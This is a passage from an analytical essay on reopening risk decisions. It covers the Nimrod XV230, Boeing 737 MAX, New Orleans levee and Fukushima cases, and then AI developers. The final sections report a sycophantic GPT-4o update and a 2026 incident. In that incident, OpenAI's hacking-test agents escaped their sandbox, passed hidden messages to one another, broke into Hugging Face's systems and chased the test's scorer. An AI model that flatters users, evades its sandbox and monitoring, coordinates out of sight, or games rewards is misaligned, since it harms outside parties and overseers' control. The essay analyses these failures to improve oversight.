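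Others blame government policy. Netanyahu's governments had let Qatari money into Gaza, and Israel had issued more work permits to Gazans in the hope of keeping the territory quiet. Critics say this policy made sense only if Hamas was deterred, so few people had an incentive to show that it wasn't. Netanyahu's office replies that the intelligence agencies told him Hamas was deterred, and that nobody warned him of an attack from Gaza. Both accounts could be true. A review department inside military intelligence can question an estimate, but it is unlikely to get ministers to reconsider a policy based on that estimate.

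Perhaps the reform worked and Israel was unlucky. Suppose Israel had a 4% chance of a disastrous surprise each year before the reform and a 2% chance afterwards. It would still have a 64% chance of at least one such surprise in 50 years, compared with 87% without the reform. One failure in half a century is therefore weak evidence that the reform achieved nothing. The decades without a surprise invasion by Egypt are also weak evidence that it succeeded, because the two countries made peace in 1979.

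The most convincing explanation is that Israel improved its warnings but kept depending on them. In 1973, a small regular army had to hold off an attack until reservists arrived. In 2023, a thin force on the Gaza border relied on a fence, sensors and intelligence. Both arrangements could cope with an attack that analysts predicted but were badly exposed to one they missed. Better analysis makes a miss less likely but doesn't protect the people at the border if one occurs.

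Reviewers who took this seriously would have asked what the border force could do with no warning. They might then have recommended more troops, weapons in the villages, or a rehearsed plan for retaking a lost base. These measures cost money, and Israel had other borders to guard. But the planners could have weighed those costs without deciding what Hamas wanted, which they got wrong.

### Nimrod XV230: a safety case for an aircraft everyone trusted

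On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review for the government. *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and touched a very hot air pipe in a bay beside the fuselage.

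The danger had built up in stages. The original designers put a hot pipe near fuel in the 1960s. In about 1979, engineers added a cooling system that brought more hot pipework into the same bay. The RAF hurriedly fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment during the Falklands War of 1982 and made it permanent in 1989. The design was flawed from the start, and the later changes made the original safety judgement even less reliable.

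The Ministry of Defence had a chance to discover this between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, was to identify every hazard and show that it was under control. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and the ministry's project team was responsible for approving the result.

Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

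Thirty years without a catastrophic fire could not replace an inspection of the pipes, because a record that long is possible even when the risk is large. If the chance of such a fire had been 9.5% a year, the fleet would still have had about a 5% chance of going 30 years without one. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when BAE finished its work, and a risk of about 18% a year would have left the same 5% chance of a clean record over that period. Nobody thinks the true risk was that high.

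The safety case also contradicted the maintenance records. It rated a fuel leak in the relevant system as "improbable", meaning it might happen once to one aircraft in the life of the whole fleet. The Nimrod MR2 fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. Most leaks did not threaten a hot pipe, but someone who had looked up the figure would have struggled to justify the rating.

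### Open hazards and dependent reviewers

BAE handed over its work at a meeting in late summer 2004. It had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with little more than a recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team did not ask the questions that would have revealed this, and later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis he considered inadequate.

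It is acceptable for a safety case to contain open hazards, and an honest list of them is one of the most useful things it can include. The mistake was to treat the list as finished because it existed. It would have helped to have a simple rule that nobody could accept the safety case until each open hazard had an owner, a deadline and a decision about whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime.

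QinetiQ should have caught this, but according to Haddon-Cave, its staff supported the safety case without properly reading BAE's reports. The company was independent of BAE but worked for the project team, which wanted the task finished. The safety case had passed three organisations, but because each relied on the others, their three checks provided little more assurance than one.

The ministry had another chance in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on a different Nimrod, XV227, which landed safely. The incident showed that the pipes were ageing and could damage whatever was near them, and Haddon-Cave called it a wake-up call. Engineers dealt with the failed pipe, but nobody used the incident to reopen the whole safety case.

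Haddon-Cave also blamed pressure from above. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years while being repeatedly reorganised. Officers were preoccupied with change and savings when they should have been concentrating on airworthiness. This makes the project team's failures easier to understand, but it doesn't explain BAE's conduct at the meeting, because its representatives could have been frank at no extra expense.

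### What changed after the Nimrod

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, with power to regulate the people who operate and buy military aircraft. Named officers, called duty holders, became personally responsible for the risks to the crews under them. This addressed the weakness Haddon-Cave had found, in which the team responsible for an aircraft's budget and schedule also judged whether it was safe.

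He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He intended the new name to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the same concern in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. That approach would have suited the Nimrod, but an analyst paid to find danger will always find some, and someone else still has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

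Meanwhile, in May 2008, the coroner at the inquest into the 14 deaths said that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and urged the ministry to ground the fleet. Ministers separately decided to keep it flying, arguing that they had stopped air-to-air refuelling and restricted the use of the hot pipes. That decision was more defensible than the original sign-off because the ministry now knew about the hazard and had tried to remove both the fuel and the heat. The RAF retired the fleet in March 2010 without another such fire, but it flew for less than two years after the inquest, which is too short a period to prove much.

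The Nimrod no longer flies, so the reforms can only be judged by the safety of other aircraft. In July 2012 two RAF Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three airmen. Neither jet had a collision warning system, although the ministry had been considering one for years. The new authority investigated the collision and reported openly. Such a regulator makes a known hazard harder to forget, but the ministry still has to pay to fix it.

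### Should a review name the people responsible?

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, five from the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. He said he named only people whose conduct fell well below what anyone could reasonably have expected of them at the time, given their rank and role. This standard excludes hindsight and allows for ordinary mistakes.

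The argument for naming individuals is that a finding against an organisation can leave nobody responsible, as in the inquiry into the Riyadh bombing. An engineer who knows his name will appear beside his signature has a reason to read what he signs. The families of the dead also wanted more than an account of institutional failings.

Leveson takes the opposite view. In her *CAST Handbook* (2019), a guide to analysing accidents, she calls blame the enemy of safety and tells investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. A reviewer who has found someone to blame may stop looking. In the Nimrod case, for example, readers could conclude that ten better people would have saved the aircraft, even though the cuts and reorganisations would have put them under the same pressure. Haddon-Cave's review was also not a trial, and he heard evidence in private and without oaths.

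Fear also affects what witnesses disclose. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research showing that people become more defensive and share less when an assessment might lead to punishment. They counted only debriefs with a developmental, nonpunitive purpose, so the average improvement they found may not apply to a commission that recommends dismissals.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially, with protection from punishment except in serious cases. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but it gave investigators many more near misses to learn from.

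Israel's recent experience shows the problem with using one process both to learn lessons and to discipline officers. After Zamir used the Turgeman panel's work to discipline officers, the defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered the ministry's comptroller to re-examine its findings and held up senior appointments. The argument turned to which generals deserved punishment and who had the authority to decide. This gave officers who knew something awkward about Jericho Wall good reason to consult a lawyer before sharing it.

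Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, investigators examine civil aviation accidents solely to prevent more of them, and separate proceedings deal with blame. The separation is never complete, because prosecutors read the published reports and courts can sometimes order the release of evidence. It is also hard on bereaved families, who may wait years for the proceedings on blame. But it lets investigators promise witnesses limited protection at the start, when memories are fresh and other aircraft with the same fault may still be flying.

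## What happened when civil authorities reopened a risk decision, or did not?

In three well-documented civil disasters, people had evidence against a key assumption while there was still time to act on it. They had about three months with the Boeing 737 MAX, three years at Fukushima and 26 years in New Orleans.

### Boeing 737 MAX: the pilots who were supposed to respond at once

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. A single faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down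 again five seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond immediately. Federal Aviation Administration guidance allowed manufacturers to make that assumption, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB. The assumption let Boeing classify the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less protection in the design. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A real fault would also shake the captain's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the test pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than airline pilots would.

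In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and called the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents, but found no record that Boeing told the FAA. The aircraft's chief project engineer said he learned of the test only in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee. The risk model was therefore wrong from the start, and someone at Boeing had the evidence more than four years before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

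In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and flew the rest of the way with manual trim. After landing, the captain reported the warning messages to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew fought more than 20 activations in about six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

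### The FAA's second look

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the name because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that pilots could not understand what the aircraft was doing without an explanation of MCAS, and criticised the FAA for not requiring training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, under pressure from its customers.

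In an analysis dated 3 December, the FAA then predicted that leaving the software as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, across a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended this decision at a congressional hearing by saying the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough in the meantime.

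The forecast was 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service at the time. If about 400 flew for the seven months until the fix, they would add up to 233 such years, so the chance of another crash in that time was about 2.4%. It would be somewhat higher if the fleet took many years to reach full size. The House Committee described the forecast as one fatal crash every two years, which makes the decision look indefensible because that rate assumes the full fleet. The forecast did not show that another crash was imminent, and regulators could reasonably argue about whether to accept the risk.

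The weak input in the calculation was the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. This table changes only that figure.

| Pilots who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes before the fix | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the FAA's assumption | 0.02 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 70% |

By December the Indonesian investigators had described two crews who faced the fault, one of which lost the aircraft. If pilots failed only 1% of the time, there would be about a 2% chance of at least one failure in two attempts. Two flights are a tiny sample and a biased one, because the public heard about the first crew only after the second had crashed. Pilots also knew more after the directive. Still, nothing in that record supported a failure rate as low as 1%, and the analysts were relying on the same belief about pilots that the crash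 had called into question.

A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December. The committee's staff could not establish which senior officials saw it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told them he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". He argued that cockpit design normally relies on pilots, which is true but does not show how well pilots respond to this particular fault.

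Another FAA office had begun an audit of how the agency approved MCAS. Its draft, dated 8 February, found no breach of the rules. The reviewers listed some of Boeing's assumptions as opportunities for improvement that did not require corrective action.

### The second crash and what the FAA changed

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Data from the flight recorder suggests that the pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive instructed. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The motor was apparently switched back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The directive had also relied on the assumption that pilots who knew the procedure could save the aircraft.

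China, Britain and many other countries had grounded the aircraft by 12 March. That evening the FAA announced that it had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding it. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two crashes and described a part from the wreckage which indicated that the flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. He told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m. The other regulators had in effect grounded the aircraft until it was shown to be safe, without waiting, as the FAA did, for evidence of danger.

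In September the NTSB revisited the assumption and recommended that Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for all the warnings a pilot might face at once. It wanted the same done for all other US-certified airliners, since their manufacturers could have relied on the same guidance, and it asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods of predicting how pilots respond. In 2002, before Boeing designed the 737 MAX, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found the existing methods unsatisfactory.

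Regulators from several countries took part in another inquiry, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The House Committee quotes their finding that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups at the FAA in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. When the FAA assessed the redesigned aircraft, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing, according to HSToday's summary of an inspector general's review. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that the agency identified from the two accidents. The aircraft returned to service after the FAA approved it in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding.

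The FAA's December 2018 decision on the 737 MAX got less scrutiny than the aircraft itself. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA compared only its best estimate of a risk with its safety limits. The panel wanted the FAA to consider the full range of plausible estimates, which for the 737 MAX would have included the lower rows of the table. The panel also found no documented process for independent review. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reported that the FAA declined to discuss the December analysis with the panel, so the panel improved the method without examining the decision that had prompted its work. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. He recommended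 that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and the agency agreed.

### New Orleans: a new plan for the old storm

The US Army Corps of Engineers designed New Orleans's hurricane defences around a single hypothetical storm. The US Weather Bureau had defined it in 1959 as the most severe hurricane reasonably characteristic of the region. Congress authorised the project in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city.

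Two kinds of evidence later undermined the design. The National Weather Service published revised criteria for the storm in 1979. The land was also sinking, along with the markers surveyors used to measure height. If a marker has sunk by one foot and engineers still use its old recorded height, a wall meant to stand 14 feet above the sea will stand only 13 feet above it. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) traced what the Corps did over the following decades. Claims Journal (2007), summarising an earlier version of that work, reported that local Corps officials failed to use the updated land heights or adjust their plans to the newer hurricane research.

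The Corps had plenty of opportunities to revisit its decision, because construction went on for 40 years. According to *Improved Planning Needed by Corps of Engineers* (1982), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the project should have been complete in 1978 but was only half finished four years later. A court had halted part of the original plan, which depended on large barriers to keep a storm surge out of Lake Pontchartrain. In the mid-1980s the Corps decided to recommend higher levees instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* explains that litigation, cost and local preferences all influenced this choice, and that the Corps intended the new design to give the same level of protection as the old one. The Corps did not reconsider how strong the storm might be.

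Woolley and Shabman found many reasons for the slow work. Local governments struggled to obtain land and pay their share of the cost, lawsuits delayed decisions, and the Corps repeatedly had to ask Congress for more money. A stronger design storm would have required higher walls and probably made these problems worse, while many residents were still waiting for the first walls.

An engineer could therefore have had a good reason to finish the weaker design. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unfinished system fails once in 30 years on average, the old design once in 100 years and an improved design once in 200. If the Corps finished the old design immediately, the city would have about a 39% chance of flooding over 50 years. If it left the system unfinished for ten years while preparing the improved design, the chance would be about 42%. A better standard can therefore increase the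 total risk if it takes long enough to put in place.

That argument doesn't justify using outdated land heights. Designing for a stronger storm would have required asking Congress for more protection than it had approved. Engineers needed correct land heights just to provide the approved protection, and they could have used them for each wall they had not yet built.

When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, some walls were about two feet lower than their designers had intended, and water poured over many of them. Other flooding came from two drainage canals, where walls gave way before the water reached the top because the soil beneath them was weaker than the designers had thought. On one of those canals, London Avenue, the Corps had wanted floodgates, but the local sponsors chose walls. Designing for the correct storm and building the walls to the correct height would have reduced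 the flooding but not prevented all of it.

The chronology is a useful model for a post-decision review, partly because Woolley and Shabman did not have to find someone to blame. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *HPDC Final Report* states that the Corps asked them to explain its decisions rather than evaluate them. They worked from memoranda and reports, many of which officials had written long before Hurricane Katrina, while other teams studied why the walls failed. This approach limits the influence of hindsight and makes it easier to see how a series of small choices kept the old design storm in use. However, readers have to judge for themselves whether those choices were reasonable. The two economists also had long-standing ties to the Corps institute that sponsored their work, so an evaluation would have needed authors with more independence.

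### Fukushima: a calculation that led to more study

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the main reactors of its Fukushima Daiichi plant on ground about 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 it was planning for a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres. That year a government research body warned that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including stretches with no record of one. The body estimated the chance for any particular stretch at about 6% in 30 years.

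After an earthquake damaged a TEPCO plant other than Fukushima in 2007, the company reviewed its tsunami defences. Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) reports the prosecutors' claim that three senior executives regularly took part in the review. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima, and TEPCO considered building a sea wall. In July one of the executives, Sakae Muto, asked for a further study by civil engineers instead. TEPCO did not protect the plant in the meantime. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

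It was reasonable for TEPCO to want a study, since experts disagreed about the government's warning and a sea wall that high would have been a huge project. But TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions while it waited for the study, such as fitting watertight doors and putting a spare generator on higher ground. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.6% over the three years that passed. A Japanese court later put the executives' liability to the company at 13.3 trillion yen. If an earthquake on that stretch would have caused a loss of that size, the expected loss from three years without protection was about 80 billion yen. Someone who thought this calculation had only a one in ten chance of being right would still have had reason to spend up to 8 billion yen on precautions that worked.

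The operator of the Tokai No. 2 plant, farther down the coast, did act on a provisional estimate. It raised a wall around its cooling pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami forecast. The work was almost complete when the tsunami struck in March 2011. One pump flooded, but the others kept running and the reactor shut down safely. The waves were much lower there than at Fukushima, so the plant was easier to protect.

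### Why the Japanese courts disagreed

| Date | Court | Issue | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the state compensate residents? | No |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | Yes, four of them, for 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No, as a lower court had found |
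| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Were the two surviving defendants criminally negligent? | No, which made the acquittals final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | No, which overturned the award of 2022 |

TEPCO itself had to compensate residents whatever the answers, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry association, reported that the Supreme Court had settled the company's liability in March 2022. It also noted that high courts had ruled against the state in three of the four cases the Supreme Court decided that June.

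Claims Journal reported that the Supreme Court considered the disaster unforeseeable but accepted that the experts' predictions were credible. These statements are consistent if "unforeseeable" referred to the particular tsunami that came. The earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation, and water reached the plant from a wider range of directions. The majority thought that a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the actual one.

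TEPCO had been able to foresee since 2008 that a tsunami might rise above the reactors' ground level. The exact size of the tsunami matters much less for deciding whether to make a generator room watertight than for designing a sea wall. Similarly, the commander at Khobar Towers did not need to predict the size of the bomb to hold an evacuation drill.

The rulings also differ because the courts were answering different legal questions. In the criminal case, the prosecution argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until it was protected, which required strong evidence of danger. According to Newsday, the Supreme Court found that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of the size that struck. In the shareholders' case, the courts had to decide whether the directors had taken proper care of the company. Nuclear Engineering International described the central question as whether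 their inaction after the 2008 estimate was acceptable. The district court thought it was not, because it found the government's assessment "scientifically credible" (quoted in JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*), but the high court disagreed.

The final rulings favour the executives, and under the ex ante standard it was reasonable not to punish them. But the rulings don't show that TEPCO was right to keep running the plant without extra protection. The judges decided whether the state had broken the law and whether particular people should pay damages or go to prison, and they could do so without determining the best precaution available in July 2008.

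### Nuclear reviews that do not wait for an alarm

In most countries with nuclear plants, operators must carry out a broad safety review about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that they compare the plant with current standards and knowledge, including knowledge of earthquakes and floods. The review is an occasion to reopen the original decision even if no one is willing to raise the alarm.

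Japanese nuclear plants had reviews every ten years before 2011, but these did not lead to better flood protection at Fukushima. An operator can keep to the review schedule and still copy the previous flood estimate. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had no clear legal power to make existing plants meet new standards. In 2012, Japan created a more independent regulator and gave it that power.

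The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on continuous oversight, so it does not require a review every ten years. After Fukushima, the commission told every operator to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with modern data and methods. For many plants, at least one new estimate was worse than the hazard in the original design.

The commission's staff then proposed a rule that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority preferred to consider each plant separately, under a long-standing policy that the commission must usually justify the cost of an upgrade before ordering it. Jeff Baran, who dissented, objected that plants could keep basing their preparations on decades-old hazard calculations.

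The majority's case-by-case approach can be defended, since a small increase in the estimated flood might make no difference to a plant on high ground, and an expensive upgrade there could take money from more useful work. But this approach leaves the old design in force until someone proves the need for a change. The commission had required every operator to update its risk model, but not to update its safety measures to match.

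### What decided whether anyone acted?

| Case | Who had the evidence | Who could act on it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | FAA analysts and a review board in Seattle | The FAA's leaders | Kept the fleet flying while Boeing rewrote the software |
| New Orleans | The Corps's local engineers | The Corps for accurate heights, and Congress and local sponsors for a stronger design | Kept building to the old figures |
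| Fukushima | TEPCO's specialists, then its executives | The executives | Asked for a study and added no protection in the meantime |

Getting evidence to a senior person quickly helps, but it explains only part of what happened. At the FAA, Bahrami asked for the grounding soon after he saw the matching flight paths, so it might have mattered if someone had gone through the December analysis with him and questioned the 1%. In New Orleans, the people who understood the new storm data could not authorise a bigger project. At Fukushima, the calculation took only about four months to reach an executive with the power to act, but the plant was still unprotected three years later.

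The default also mattered, because each old decision, like Britain's pandemic plan, stayed in force unless someone argued for changing it. Muto did not have to sign a statement that the plant was safe to run for another three years, and the FAA's leaders did not have to approve the assumption about pilots again. With such a requirement, they would at least have had to ask what the old decisions were based on.

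Like Vaughan's study of *Challenger*, these disasters can't show how often waiting is a mistake, but the case for cheap temporary precautions doesn't depend on knowing that. The FAA could have required training on MCAS without grounding the fleet, the Corps could have corrected its heights without designing for a stronger storm, and TEPCO could have made its generators watertight without building a sea wall. Each could have done this while still arguing about whether the new evidence was right.

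## Which decisions by AI developers rested on outdated risk models?

Boeing, TEPCO and the Army Corps of Engineers each had months or years between the first evidence against its risk model and the disaster, but AI developers have sometimes had only days. AI developers have also done most of the reviews of their decisions themselves, so what the public knows depends heavily on what they chose to publish.

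### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main AI model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them when they were angry or doubtful, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

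The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, yet none of the pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' misgivings and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

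The key assumption was that replies people liked were good for them. The trial could not test this because people tend to like flattery, so a good result was about as likely whether or not the model flattered them. User approval also shaped the model's training, because OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

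A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If the update were to seriously harm one user in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 people would have a 90% chance of including nobody who was harmed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean 5,000 people harmed.

OpenAI's risk model was partly wrong from the start, since the company knew about sycophancy and had no test for it. It was also partly out of date. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery could do far more damage to someone thinking of giving up their medication than to someone working on a spreadsheet.

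OpenAI could have asked the testers to work out what felt wrong while a small share of users tried the update for longer. The approval is still defensible, because testers probably have misgivings about many updates, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. The mistake was also quick to undo, since restoring the old version took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

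### OpenAI and Hugging Face: tests that relied on a sandbox

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that it applies to the versions its customers use.

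The decision to run the tests this way relied on isolating the models. In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which the models could only install software packages, through a service OpenAI hosted. The agents (copies of a model that carry out a task on their own, using tools) found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

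OpenAI had evidence against its key assumption well before the attack. This table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another in the package service and use it to reach the internet | An internal team notices some of this, but its significance does not reach the leaders who handle the July outage |
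| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity on the research network | Responders trace it to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | The package service fails, and responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service, closes the known gaps and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
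| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the breach |

Agents first reached the internet through the package service 54 days before the alert on 19 July. Even that alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of its own role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

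Other public evidence included two earlier escapes listed by Fortune (2026). In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model, which it had told to try to escape, had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. In May, OpenAI said that one of its internal models had got round its sandbox's restrictions to post test results on a public website. Neither model attacked another company, but both cases made it harder to assume that a sandbox would hold.

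### Two decisions to carry on

The original approval may have been reasonable. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and even the firm that made the package service did not know about its flaws. The decisions to continue in June and July are harder to defend.

The alert on 27 June came from a hacking test, where the responders would expect a lot of suspicious activity. If such tests set off alarms every week, one more alarm is weak evidence of an escape. But the responders had also established that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, which contradicted the assumption that the agents worked alone and stayed in their sandboxes.

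By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the service that was supposed to restrict them. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests without asking whether agents that had found one unknown flaw might find another. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI could not have predicted which flaw they would find next, but it did not need to know that to revise its risk model. The engineers who dealt with the burst pipe on Nimrod XV227 had likewise left the safety case unchanged.

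OpenAI had less drastic options than giving up the tests. In many training runs and most internal coding, it already used software to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors did not run on the hacking tests. It could have switched them on before restarting. It could also have removed the package service from the research environment, as it did after 20 July, though this would probably have delayed some experiments.

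### How many agents, and what they were after

OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, access to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

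Those numbers matter because a sandbox that is safe for one agent may not be safe for a thousand. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of escaping, there would be a 70% chance that at least one escaped. The agents could also tell one another what they had found, so one escape could lead to hundreds more. An approver who considered only the risk from a single run would have missed both problems.

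METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the secret code that counted as an answer, but they had read online that the scorer might also check how they got it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents broke into another company's servers without improving their scores. A developer who thought the agents only wanted answers might hide the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

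In its technical report, OpenAI said organisations' threat models should no longer assume that sophisticated hacking needs continuous human direction, that it must proceed one step at a time, or that attention and coordination limit an attacker as they limit a person. Agents can also combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls, because any one of them may fail.

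It also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

### From a security problem to misalignment

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI treated the attack mainly as a security incident. It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and mentioned alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but most of its remedies were tighter controls and software fixes. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", in an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter. By 26 August, OpenAI was describing the agents' actions as misaligned and had identified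 four causes: cheating to earn rewards, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

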